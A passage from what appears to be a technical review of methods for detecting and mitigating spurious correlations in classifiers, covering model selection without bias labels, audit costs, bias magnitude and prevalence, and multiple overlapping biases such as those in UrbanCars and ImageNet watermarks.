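|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.792 | 0.740 | 0.943 | 0.805 |
| Just Train Twice, overall accuracy | 0.925 | 0.734 | 0.948 | 0.786 |
| Just Train Twice, groups by class and cue | 0.925 | 0.791 | 0.943 | 0.831 |
| Just Train Twice, groups by class and second attribute | 0.890 | 0.791 | 0.947 | 0.786 |
| The same groups, each split in two at random | 0.890 | 0.734 | 0.943 | 0.786 |
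| Just Train Twice, groups by class, cue and second attribute | 0.922 | 0.682 | 0.943 | 0.831 |

When selected by overall accuracy, Just Train Twice clearly beat ERM only on MNIST. Alloula and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to the simplicity of the task. They don't count the 0.005 difference on CelebA as an improvement because it is about as large as the variation between training runs.

Labels helped on CheXpert and CivilComments, but only when they were the right ones. On CheXpert, the AUC ranged from 0.682, well below ERM, to 0.791, well above it, depending on the grouping. Splitting groups in two at random adds no information, yet it lowered the AUC from 0.791 to 0.734. Many entries in the full results match to the third decimal, including the standard deviation, so different groupings probably led to choosing among the same few trained models, and a small change in the groups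 was enough to change which model was chosen.

The grouping with the most information did worst on CheXpert, possibly because some of its eight groups have so few images. The rarest groups each make up 1.25% of the biased data, and the whole dataset has 3,225 images, so each of these groups has at most about 40 images, and far fewer for validation.

Alloula and colleagues found that the performance of methods that use the labels in training also depends on the grouping. In the X-rays, the ordinary model's accuracy on the biased validation set differed by about 12 points between men and women. But balancing the sexes leaves the pacemaker matching the diagnosis in 87.5% of images, because each sex already makes up half of the data. Balancing the four combinations of diagnosis and pacemaker lowers this to 50%. Across datasets and methods, grouping by the second attribute made performance worse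 than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments. A gap in accuracy between two groups is therefore weak evidence that their labels are the ones to collect.

Labels of the right kind can help even when some of them are wrong. Group DRO and resampling lost accuracy once more than 10% of the labels for class and cue were wrong, but they still beat ERM. This is somewhat encouraging for methods that guess the labels, although a biased model's wrong guesses are unlikely to be as random as the errors in this experiment.

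### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

In a benchmark published in 2023, Yang and colleagues used a simpler method to select models when bias labels were missing. They chose by *worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on the class where a model does worst, which requires only class labels. The benchmark covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each pairing of algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best with three random seeds.

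They tested this rule separately as a way to decide when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with an oracle that stopped at the best moment. The average covers six datasets and excludes Waterbirds. MIMICNotes contains clinical notes used to predict death, and MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs.

| Score used to stop training | Average | CelebA | MIMICNotes | MetaShift |
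|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| AUC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 1.9 |

Choosing models by worst-class accuracy works much better on average than choosing them by overall accuracy, but the advantage varies by dataset. It is about 20 points on MIMICNotes, where the main problem is a rare class, and less than half a point on MetaShift, where Yang and colleagues identify a spurious correlation but no class imbalance. The rule seems to work mostly by rejecting models that perform poorly on a rare class. This also protects the worst group when that group belongs to the rare class, as blond men do in CelebA.

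On Waterbirds, the rule can miss a complete failure on the worst group, water birds on land. With the training mix of backgrounds, the ERM network from the first Waterbirds table would get 95.1% of water birds right, although it gets only 72.6% of those on land. If it got every water bird on land wrong, it would still get 91.5% of the class right. The selection score would fall by less than four points, and a model could make up most of that on the other 95% of water birds.

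Selecting the model with the highest worst-class accuracy fails when the classes are equally common and equally biased. Suppose the background matches the bird in 98% of the images in each class. A network that uses only the background then scores 98% on both classes. It has higher worst-class and overall accuracy than a network that ignores the background and correctly identifies 95% of the birds in each class.

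Yang and colleagues found that selecting models without bias labels lowered scores by less than two points on average compared with selection that used them. This small drop doesn't mean that debiasing worked. Just Train Twice averaged 60.1% over the 12 datasets, against 59.9% for ERM, and without one set of chest X-rays, ERM leads by about 1.5 points. On CelebA, Just Train Twice scored 48.3% and ERM 57.6%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a large gain for Just Train Twice with label-based tuning.

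Methods that retrain the last layer with balanced classes did best, at up to 66.2%. To see why, Yang and colleagues balanced the classes separately for the encoder and the last layer. They sorted the datasets by the main way the test data differed from the training data.

| Main difference | Gain from a balanced encoder | Gain from a balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|
| A cue goes with the class in training only | −0.3 | +8.1 |
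| Some classes are rare in training | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Some attribute values are rare in training | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Some attribute values never occur in training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The gains are in points of worst-group accuracy over ERM. Balancing the last layer helps a lot with the first two problems but doesn't help with the others. Larger and more varied pretraining data also consistently raised worst-group accuracy, without any debiasing method.

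### Guessing the groups

A selection score can detect a failure inside a class only if the class is divided into groups. uLA, which Tsirigotis and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a biased model to make this division and applies it in both training and validation. It first trains an encoder by self-supervised learning, in which the encoder learns to extract features from images without class labels, typically by matching altered copies of the same picture. It then freezes the encoder and fits a linear classifier on top to predict the class labels. This classifier is the biased model, and the class $b$ that it predicts replaces the bias label.

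The final network gives each class $k$ a score $h_k(x)$. During training, uLA adjusts these scores by how often each class occurs among the examples with the same guess:

$$\ell(x,y)=-\log\frac{\exp\!\big(h_y(x)+\log \hat P(y\mid b)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\!\big(h_k(x)+\log \hat P(k\mid b)\big)}$$

Suppose the biased model calls a duck in the woods a land bird, and only 2% of the training images it labels "land bird" show water birds. During training, uLA subtracts 3.9 from the network's score for "water bird" and almost nothing from its score for "land bird", so the network can classify the duck correctly only if it finds strong evidence in the bird itself. uLA drops this adjustment after training.

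For validation, uLA groups the examples by true class and by the label its biased linear classifier guesses, then averages the accuracies of the groups with equal weight. Water birds that the classifier calls land birds therefore count as much as those it gets right, however few there are. The score's usefulness depends on how well the guesses reflect the bias. If the classifier has learned to recognise birds rather than backgrounds, the rare groups contain its ordinary mistakes, such as blurred photographs, and the score is a poor measure of reliance on backgrounds.

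In the CHORD paper's comparison table, Li and colleagues mark uLA as using bias labels for validation. This appears to be a mistake, since uLA's purpose is to avoid them. The confusion may come from uLA's validation score, which looks like ordinary group-balanced accuracy but uses guessed groups.

Tsirigotis and colleagues also questioned whether bias labels are the only hidden information that earlier methods rely on. They built a test on images of simple objects in which some combinations of attributes never occurred in training, although each attribute value occurred in other combinations. Existing label-free methods did no better than ERM, but uLA did. The failure makes sense for methods that repeat or upweight rare examples, because they need at least a few exceptions to the bias in the training data, and the missing combinations had no examples to repeat or upweight.

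XRM, or cross-risk minimisation, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed, guesses the groups from mistakes on unseen examples:

1. It splits the training examples into two random halves and trains one network on each.
2. During training, each network also predicts the examples in the other half. Where it confidently disagrees with a label, its twin is likely to train on that prediction instead of the label. This makes both networks rely more and more on the features that were easiest to learn.
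3. After training, XRM compares each label with the prediction of the network that never trained on that example. Examples with a disagreement, or cross-mistake, go into one environment and the rest into another.
4. A method such as Group DRO then trains on these environments, and researchers choose its settings by accuracy on the worst inferred group.

Like AFR, XRM uses mistakes on held-out examples, so it doesn't depend on stopping the first stage at the right moment. Pezeshki and colleagues choose XRM's settings by counting the labels its twin models changed, which needs no bias labels either. They report worst-group accuracy about as high as with human-annotated groups.

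The impossibility theorem applies to both methods. uLA and XRM must each guess the same groups and favour the same feature on both versions of the coloured digits. The guessed groups in the validation data have the same flaw, so a high validation score can make a wrong guess look right. Wrong class labels will also show up as cross-mistakes.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues remove the settings that need tuning. Their method, TAB, records each training example's loss after every pass through the data. It then splits each class into two clusters by loss history, repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size, and trains a new network. On Waterbirds, repeating examples this way raised the share of bias-conflicting examples from 5% to 66%.

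TAB raised worst-group accuracy over ERM from 44.9% to 55.9% on Waterbirds and from 34.8% to 40.0% on CelebA. Group DRO, which used bias labels in training but was selected by overall accuracy, scored 68.5% and 85.7%. TAB avoids a bad choice of settings, but on CelebA it recovers only about a tenth of the difference between ERM and Group DRO.

### A small validation set with the same bias

Most benchmarks have far more bias-conflicting validation images than a hospital could collect for a rare condition. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five correction methods under harsher conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and a cue matched the class in 98% of the images in one or both classes. This left eight training images and two validation images in each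 rare group.

The nine dataset variants include synthetic squares on light or dark backgrounds, smiling faces with a stronger or fainter watermark, and tissue samples whose colour differs by hospital. Another set, of ovarian follicles, is naturally biased and has somewhat more images in its rare groups. All methods started from the same biased networks. Four of them used bias labels: DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. The last two estimate which direction in the network's features corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC then removes this direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

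Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) needs no bias labels. It alters each image slightly until the network's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the true class has changed too. If a darker watermark changes the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the expert still labels the image "not smiling", and CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with that label.

Averaging the published scores over the nine variants gives the following results, where the bias labels are the true ones.

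| Method | Average of the group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine variants. But its expert was a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on a version of the data without the bias, which nobody would have in practice. A human expert would have to judge up to 4,000 altered images for each dataset of 1,000, since CFKD makes four from each original. CFKD also failed on one version of the tissue samples, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

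DFR did poorly partly because of the study's design. It works better with held-out images, but Delzer and Bender gave every method the same data and reused training images. In most cases they reused 32 images, which the biased network usually already classified perfectly, so retraining had almost nothing to correct.

Even with true bias labels, choosing among models was unreliable. When a group has two validation images, measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time on the group has a one in four chance of getting both images right. If a researcher tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 99.7%. Real models make similar errors, which lowers this figure, but a long search over settings still favors models that scored well by chance.

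When Delzer and Bender applied P-ClArC at different depths of a hair-colour classifier, correcting the features after the sixth layer gave the best test result, but correcting them after the first layer scored best on the validation images. CFKD used a different score, the share of altered images for which the expert agreed that the class had really changed. This score requires a trustworthy expert but no group labels.

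They then repeated the experiments with bias labels from an automated tool, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). For each image, SpRAy maps how much each part of the image, or each internal feature of the network, contributed to the network's answer. It then clusters images with similar maps, on the assumption that each cluster represents a different way of reaching an answer. The labels were nearly perfect for the squares. In one version of the smiling faces, only 20% of the images that SpRAy put in one rare group belonged there, and for hair colour it produced no usable labels.

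Poor labels harmed model selection at least as much as training. On the smiling faces, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 68.7% with true labels to 57.0% with SpRAy's. One of its 20 best candidates by validation score would have come close to the original result, but another was selected because the validation images were mislabelled. On the follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels scored 68.8%, compared with 72.5% for no correction.

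### What an audit costs

A practitioner who suspects a particular cue can check a finished model by labelling examples for that cue. The number needed depends on the accuracy $p$ in the group and the acceptable error $d$. For 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

If a model's accuracy on a group is about 80%, measuring it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 246 examples from that group ($3.84\times0.16/0.0025$). If the group makes up 1% of the data and its members aren't labeled, someone has to look through about 24,600 random examples to find that many. At ten seconds per example, this takes about 68 hours.

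Comparing two models takes more examples than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85% accuracy, an auditor needs about 900 examples from the group for each model, or fewer if both models classify the same examples. Many differences between published methods are smaller than five points.

Even a large test set can have too few examples from the smallest group to measure accuracy on that group precisely. Delzer and Bender tested their hair-colour models on 20,260 images, of which only 165 were in the smallest group. On one version, RR-ClArC had a worst-group accuracy of 55.8% and CFKD 52.1%, but the margin of error for each is nearly eight points.

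Class labels can shorten the search. Water birds on land make up 1.2% of all Waterbirds training images but 5% of the water bird images. Finding 246 of them would take about 21,000 random images from the same source, or about 4,900 if only water bird images were searched. When the cue is known, it may take less work to collect the rare group deliberately, for example by photographing ducks away from water, although the new photographs may differ in other ways.

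Looking only at a model's mistakes takes even less work and can help an auditor find a suspicious cue, but it can't measure the harm the cue does. Someone who looked through the Just Train Twice error set for Waterbirds, for example, would have a good chance of noticing the backgrounds. But the set can't be used to estimate the first network's accuracy, because it contains only images that network got wrong. The network classified 12.5% of the 56 training images of water birds on land correctly, but none of the 49 in the error set. To measure the harm, the auditor needs a fresh sample chosen without regard to the model's answers.

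### Finding a cue and judging it

Bias-discovery tools are meant to reduce the number of examples a person has to inspect. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues mention several, including Domino and Spotlight, which use a model's errors to divide a dataset into subsets, and Bias-to-Text, which uses a vision-language model to describe such subsets in words. A description like "birds in a forest" gives an auditor something specific to test.

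Gradients offer a way to test such a suspicion. Delzer and Bender describe a probe that starts with images of one class, some with the suspected cue and some without. It finds the direction $v$ in the network's features that separates the two sets. It then measures

$$S=\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v$$

where $a$ are the features of an image and $f(a)$ is the network's score for a class. A large positive value means that strengthening the cue slightly would raise the score. This takes far fewer labelled images than an audit of a rare group, since the cue can be common in the class. But it measures the network's sensitivity to the cue, and an auditor still needs examples from the rare group to find out how many errors this causes.

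Tools can also find something other than what their users were looking for. On the tissue samples, SpRAy grouped together images with a black bar across part of the picture instead of separating the two hospitals. On the hair-colour task, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat these results as failures because they wanted labels for hospital and gender. But the black bar appeared only in images of one class, so it may have been a second, unplanned bias.

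They got usable clusters mostly by trying many settings and drawing the boundaries by hand, since automatic clustering almost never worked. They also knew which cue they had put into the data, and doubt that someone who didn't know it could reproduce their results.

A person then has to decide whether the network should use the cue. In the follicle images, the task is to tell early follicles from growing ones, which are usually larger. A tool could show that a network relies on size, but size is a plausible sign of growth, and the images alone don't show that it is the wrong cue. Someone has to know the biology to recognize that the stage depends on the layers of cells around the egg.

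Researchers needed the same kind of knowledge to explain the chest X-ray case that inspired the experiments of Alloula and colleagues. A diagnostic model did better on one sex than the other. Researchers first tried rebalancing the sexes and altering the parts of the images that differ between them, but neither helped. Researchers later found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires. When the test images were balanced for these, the difference in the model's performance disappeared.

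## Biases that are weak, rare, absent or several at once

A chest X-ray may show a drain, ECG wires, both or neither. The usual benchmarks are simpler. In Waterbirds, for example, the designers added only one cue, the background. Every image's background points to one of the two classes, nearly always the right one. Methods developed on such data may depend on those conditions.

### Measuring the strength and reach of a bias

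Kuang and colleagues describe a bias with two numbers. The *magnitude* of a cue value $a$, such as "drain visible", measures how far the class proportions shift among the examples that have it:

$$\rho_a=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y\mid a)\big)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid a)}$$

$P(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the whole dataset, and $P(y\mid a)$ is its share among examples with the value $a$. This quantity, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of proportions are the same. The *prevalence* of the bias is the share of examples whose cue value has a magnitude above some threshold $\theta$:

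$$\mathrm{Prv}(\theta)=\sum_{a:\,\rho_a>\theta}P(a)$$

Suppose 500 of 10,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, 500 show a chest drain, and 450 show both. Collapsed lungs appear in 5% of all X-rays, 90% of those with a drain and 0.5% of those without one. With natural logarithms, "drain" has a magnitude of 1.99 and "no drain" has a magnitude of 0.07. At a threshold of 0.1, only the drain counts as biased, so the prevalence is 0.05. For the Waterbirds training images, the same formulas give magnitudes of 0.96 for water and 0.43 for land, and a prevalence of 1.

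Kuang and colleagues compared the usual benchmarks with two datasets that were not designed to be biased. COCO is a large collection of internet photographs in which skateboards are correlated with men. COMPAS contains scores from a commercial algorithm that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and its risk levels are correlated with race. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence of bias was 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the benchmarks.

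They also give a mathematical reason to expect rare biases when there are two classes and the cue has two values. Both values can be strongly biased only if the cue is about as common as the class it goes with. Even then, if the cue and the class are both rare, the absence of the cue has almost no effect on the class proportions. In the X-ray example, drains and collapsed lungs are equally common, but "no drain" has a magnitude of only 0.07.

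The real-world evidence covers only a few pairs of attributes. Kuang and colleagues note that one pair, heavy make-up and sex in CelebA's real photographs, instead has the same pattern as the artificial benchmarks.

A bias can also do considerable harm when its prevalence is low. In the X-ray example, 50 patients have a collapsed lung but no drain, and nobody has treated them yet. They count as bias-neutral at the 0.1 threshold, but a classifier that relied only on drains would miss all of them.

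### Debiasing data with little or no bias

Kuang and colleagues made several versions of two ten-class datasets to test methods on different kinds of bias. One dataset contains coloured digits, and the other contains photographs altered by effects such as fog. The table compares ordinary training with Learning from Failure. The first three rows give accuracy on bias-conflicting test images, and the last row gives average accuracy.

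| Bias in the training data | Digits, ERM | Digits, Learning from Failure | Photographs, ERM | Photographs, Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten colours or effects predict a class, 98% of the time | 48.5% | 65.6% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| One of the ten does, 98% of the time | 85.2% | 58.0% | 55.9% | 47.7% |
| All ten do, 50% of the time | 91.1% | 68.4% | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 67.9% | 52.0% |

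Learning from Failure helps only in the first row, which resembles the usual benchmarks. In every other row it does considerably worse than ordinary training, including on the bias-conflicting images it is meant to handle better.

Kuang and colleagues trace the failure to the biased auxiliary model. If only one colour in ten predicts a digit, the auxiliary model can't classify most images correctly by colour, so it learns shapes as well. Learning from Failure gives little weight to images that the auxiliary model classifies easily, and these now include the bias-neutral ones. The final model therefore learns little from the images that best show what a digit looks like without a misleading colour. In the second row of the table, its accuracy on bias-neutral digits was 63.7%, compared with 90.3% for ERM. Kuang and colleagues also tracked the weights during training and found that bias-neutral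 images received low weights.

This explanation doesn't fully cover the third row, which Kuang and colleagues describe as a bias of low magnitude and low prevalence. The bias there is weak but not rare, because all ten colours predict a digit, each with a magnitude of about 0.37. At the threshold of 0.1 used for COCO and COMPAS, the prevalence would be 1, and Kuang and colleagues count no image in this version as bias-neutral. The auxiliary model probably still learns shapes, because colour points to the wrong digit in half of the images, but the images that lose weight as a result can't be bias-neutral.

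The last row matters most to someone who doesn't know whether a dataset is biased. Running Learning from Failure as a precaution on unbiased digits lowered accuracy by 24 points. Later methods all lowered accuracy too, but by less. Disentangled feature augmentation scored 75.2%, and a version of Learning from Failure with a more strongly biased auxiliary model scored 84.1%.

Ordinary validation accuracy isn't a reliable warning of this harm, because it can also fall when debiasing helps. If the validation digits have the same mix of colours as the training digits, the published accuracies imply that Learning from Failure lowers validation accuracy from 94.4% to 74.3% under the weak bias, where it does harm, and even more under the strong and common bias, where it helps, from 98.5% to 57.3%.

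Kuang and colleagues ran the competing methods with the default settings from the original papers. Tuning each method for each kind of bias might remove some of the damage, though tuning without bias labels is also difficult.

Results on real data are mixed. On CelebA, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by about 28 points, but average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 80.5%, more than quadrupling the overall error rate. On MultiNLI, which may be a real example of a rare bias because most sentences contain no negation word, worst-group accuracy fell by about three points. Liu and colleagues had reported a gain on MultiNLI, but their score for Just Train Twice was almost the same and their ERM score was much lower. Whether the method helps or harms on this dataset therefore depends mainly on how well the ERM baseline was trained.

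Kuang and colleagues measured the biases in COCO and COMPAS but didn't train debiased models on either. The clearest evidence about weak and rare biases therefore comes from digits and photographs to which researchers added the biasing cue.

### Destroying the intended feature first

Kuang and colleagues propose a repair called Debias in Destruction. It damages the intended feature in the auxiliary model's training examples, so that the model can learn little except the bias. The final model still trains on undamaged examples. For digits and objects, the method cuts each picture into patches and shuffles them, which breaks up shapes but preserves colours. For hair colour in CelebA, it turns the photographs grey, and for text, it shuffles the words.

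The table shows how many points Learning from Failure with this repair gains or loses relative to ERM, based on the accuracies in the table above.

| Bias in the training data | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All ten values predict a class, 98% of the time | +18.4 | +7.7 |
| One of the ten does, 98% of the time | +5.3 | −1.0 |
| All ten do, 50% of the time | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| None | −1.0 | −10.6 |

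On digits, the repair removes nearly all the harm and produces a gain when the bias is strong but rare. On photographs with a weak or rare bias, it only brings the method to about the level of ordinary training. On unbiased photographs, a large loss remains. Kuang and colleagues suggest that shuffling completely destroys the shape of a digit, whereas a network can still recognise many shuffled objects by texture or colour.

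The result also depends on how the images are damaged. On photographs with a strong but rare bias, Learning from Failure averaged 54.2% accuracy without the repair. Kuang and colleagues tried nine kinds of damage. Shuffling patches of size 8 raised accuracy to 63.1%, but the other eight gave between 50.9% and 55.8%.

The repair also helps Just Train Twice. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 81.6% and average accuracy from 80.5% to 86.9%. It also raised worst-group accuracy from 59.5% to 65.9% on CivilComments and from 73.0% to 75.7% on MultiNLI, still slightly below ERM's 76.4% on MultiNLI.

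Anyone using the repair has to know what the intended feature looks like and how to destroy it without also destroying the bias. This is often easier than naming the bias, and it adds information that the training data lack. In the coloured digits of Lin and colleagues, either shape or colour could be the intended feature, so choosing to scramble the shapes means choosing shape as the intended feature.

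Separating the two features is harder in other cases. A chest drain is recognisable by its shape, so shuffling an X-ray may destroy that cue along with the signs of disease. An insult remains recognisable in a shuffled comment, so the auxiliary model can still learn part of what makes comments toxic. Converting a photograph to grey doesn't fully hide hair colour, because blond hair is usually still lighter than black hair.

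### UrbanCars: two cues in one picture

When a dataset has several biases, removing one can make a model rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) named this problem after the arcade game in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* and built the UrbanCars dataset to study it. Each image shows a car in the centre, a scene behind it and another object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background and the object can each be urban (such as an alley and a fire hydrant) or rural (such as a forest road and a cow).

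In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. The paper's supplement (2023) gives 4,000 training images for each class, which implies the following numbers.

| Cues that match the car | Share of training images | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| Object only | 4.75% | 380 |
| Background only | 4.75% | 380 |
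| Neither | 0.25% | 20 |

Correcting one cue can strengthen the other. The background conflicts with the car in 400 images, but the object still matches the car in 380 of them (95%). A method that finds these 400 images and gives them more weight makes the background less useful but leaves the object just as useful. The final model can then classify 95% of the reweighted images correctly from the hydrants and cows alone. To make both cues useless, a method has to rely on the 20 images in which neither matches. Giving those 20 as much total weight as the 7,220 in the largest group would mean repeating each one 361 times.

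Li, Evtimov and colleagues argue that worst-group accuracy is a poor measure here because it reflects only the images in which both cues mislead. They start from the average accuracy across groups, weighted by each group's share of the training data, and measure how far accuracy falls when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are. A method that shrinks the first drop but enlarges the second has made the model rely less on the background but more on the object.

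They tested methods that use bias labels and methods that infer them, including Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and EIIL, and found that many showed this trade-off. They stopped training at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images, so even the label-free methods used bias labels to choose when to stop.

Small differences on UrbanCars may be due to chance. According to the supplement, the test set has 500 images, split evenly among the combinations of cues, so about 125 of them are unusual only in their background. If a model is right on 80% of those, the margin of error is about seven points. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a later study of how networks use visual cues, describes a test set of 1,000 images, which would reduce the margin to about five points.

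*Inference Dynamics* also separates the two cues more directly. The images consist of layers, so researchers can replace the background without changing the car or the object, or remove only the object. Any change in the network's output must then come from the part they changed. This isn't possible with ordinary photographs because there is no copy of the same scene without the object.

UrbanCars can also show how a second bias goes unnoticed. *ExMap* (2024) turns the dataset into a single-cue benchmark by grouping the images by car and background and ignoring the object. A model that relied only on the object would score about 50% in each group on the balanced test images. On images with the same mix as the training set, it would score about 95% in each group and appear unbiased.

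### How completely one cue can replace another

*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) gives the clearest measurements of such a trade-off. It uses images of digits whose left and right halves have different background colours. In training, the left colour matches the digit in 99% of the images and the right colour in 95%. The table gives accuracy for each combination of cues, including results for the paper's own method, DebiAN.

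| Left colour | Right colour | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | EIIL | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Matches | Conflicts | 97.1% | 4.7% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Conflicts | Matches | 27.5% | 98.6% | 70.8% | 76.5% |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 5.2% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 16.0% |
| Average | | 57.4% | 52.0% | 69.7% | 72.0% |

The ordinary network relies mostly on the left colour. Learning from Failure almost completely removes this reliance, raising accuracy from 27.5% to 98.6% when only the left colour conflicts. But the final model now relies just as heavily on the right colour, and accuracy falls from 97.1% to 4.7% when only the right colour conflicts. A researcher who had labelled only the left colour would have concluded that the debiasing had succeeded.

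This result comes from the auxiliary model, which tends to learn whatever is easiest and so found only the easier of the two biases. Li, Hoogs and Xu found that, during training, it detected conflicts in the left colour perfectly but did no better than chance on the right colour.

DebiAN tries to avoid this by looking for biases repeatedly while the classifier trains. A second network, the discoverer, takes images of one class and divides them into two groups so that the classifier does much better on one group than on the other. Let $p_i$ be the classifier's probability for the correct class of image $i$, and $b_i$ the discoverer's probability that the image belongs to the first group. The average probabilities in the two groups are

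$$\bar P_{1}=\frac{\sum_i b_i\,p_i}{\sum_i b_i},\qquad \bar P_{2}=\frac{\sum_i (1-b_i)\,p_i}{\sum_i (1-b_i)}$$

and the discoverer minimises $-\log|\bar P_1-\bar P_2|$. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and 0.8 for two ducks on a lake, and 0.2 and 0.1 for two ducks in the woods. Separating the lake from the woods gives group averages of 0.85 and 0.15, a difference of 0.70. Putting one duck from each place in each group can give a difference of zero. A further penalty discourages the discoverer from putting every image in the same group.

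The two networks take turns. After the discoverer updates its groups, the classifier trains with more weight on images from the group where it does worse. As the classifier stops relying on one colour, the other may explain more of its mistakes, and the discoverer can then detect it. Both colours were detectable from the first pass through the data.

DebiAN had the highest average accuracy on the digits, 72.0%, but much bias remained. When both colours conflict, its accuracy was 16.0%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten digits. This may be because DebiAN weights an image at most twice as heavily as ordinary training does, while Just Train Twice used a factor of 100 on Waterbirds. The discoverer may also detect difficulty instead of bias, since it can separate the groups by any visible property that is associated with mistakes.

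On CelebA, DebiAN raised worst-group accuracy from 37.9% to 52.9%, and Learning from Failure raised it to 43.3%. The comparison is fairly demanding because Li, Hoogs and Xu selected every model by ordinary validation accuracy, without bias labels. Using DebiAN's bias discoverer, they also found that a gender classifier relied on how much hair was visible, a cue nobody had annotated. Li, Evtimov and colleagues later included DebiAN in their tests on the newer UrbanCars dataset and found that methods for unknown biases underperformed there.

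### A watermark in ImageNet

Unplanned biases also overlap in real photographs. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many training images of cartons in ImageNet have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. When they added a similar watermark to all the validation images, the overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The validation images of cartons have no watermark, so this shortcut had lowered scores on the standard test without anyone knowing the cause.

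Larger models and more training data reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the tested models. CLIP, which was trained on image and text pairs from the internet, still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. A large public collection of such pairs also contains watermarked cartons, so collecting more data from the same source can preserve a bias.

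In these experiments, training on images with altered styles, which is meant to make networks rely less on texture, may have made them rely more on the watermark instead. The watermark's effect on carton accuracy rose from 40 to 52 points. However, the drop in overall accuracy caused by the watermark shrank from 26.7 to 17.3 points, which suggests less reliance on it. The restyled images also lowered ordinary accuracy to 60.1%, which makes the two networks hard to compare.

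Adding a second cue doesn't always make a model worse. *MiMu* (2025), a study of multiple shortcuts in transformer models, trained networks on images with a biased background, a biased watermark or both. The background did more damage than the watermark, and networks trained with both usually performed in between. Apparently, the networks relied less on the background when the watermark was also present. If so, a method that removed only the watermark could increase reliance on the background and make the model worse.

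Li, Evtimov and colleagues propose a remedy called Last Layer Ensemble, which uses a separate kind of image alteration for each known cue. For example, it might change an image's style to disrupt texture, or add watermarks at random. They report that it reduces reliance on several cues without increasing reliance on others. It needs no bias labels for individual images, but somebody has to list the cues and find a way to alter each one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues chose the easier problem of handling known cues partly because removing unknown biases is impossible without further assumptions.

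### Several weak subgroups in one class

A model can also do badly on several kinds of example within one class, for different reasons. In *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subgroups. A network classified 54.6% of aquatic mammals correctly, but only 34% of beavers and 37% of whales. Dividing the class by whether the network was right would put many beavers and whales in the same group, although they look little alike.

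Their method, DIM, looks for a separate direction for each subgroup. It represents each image by its CLIP features $x$ and records a list $z$ of facts about how the classifier handled it, such as its loss and whether its answer was right. For each class, it finds directions $w$ and $h$ of length one that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^{\top}x)(h^{\top}z)\big]$$

The direction $w$ describes a visual difference that is associated with a difference in the classifier's performance. DIM subtracts from $x$ and $z$ what this pair of directions explains, then repeats the search on the remainder to find another subgroup. It assigns each held-out image to the direction on which the image scores highest and marks the groups with the lowest accuracy as biased. For each group, DIM also retrieves similar captioned images from a large collection, and a language model summarises the captions so that a person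 can understand what the group contains.

DIM found 57.5% of the truly weak subgroups in CIFAR-100, compared with 45.0% and 35.0% for two earlier methods. But choosing two subgroups per class at random would already find 40% on average, if each class has two weak subgroups out of five, as the experiments suggest. DIM also requires the number of subgroups to look for as an input, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues gave it the true number.

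They then compared ways of using these groups. The table gives accuracy on the worst subgroup, averaged over classes, and overall accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-100, worst | CIFAR-100, overall | Breeds, worst | Breeds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 24.8% | 44.4% | 52.4% | 72.7% |
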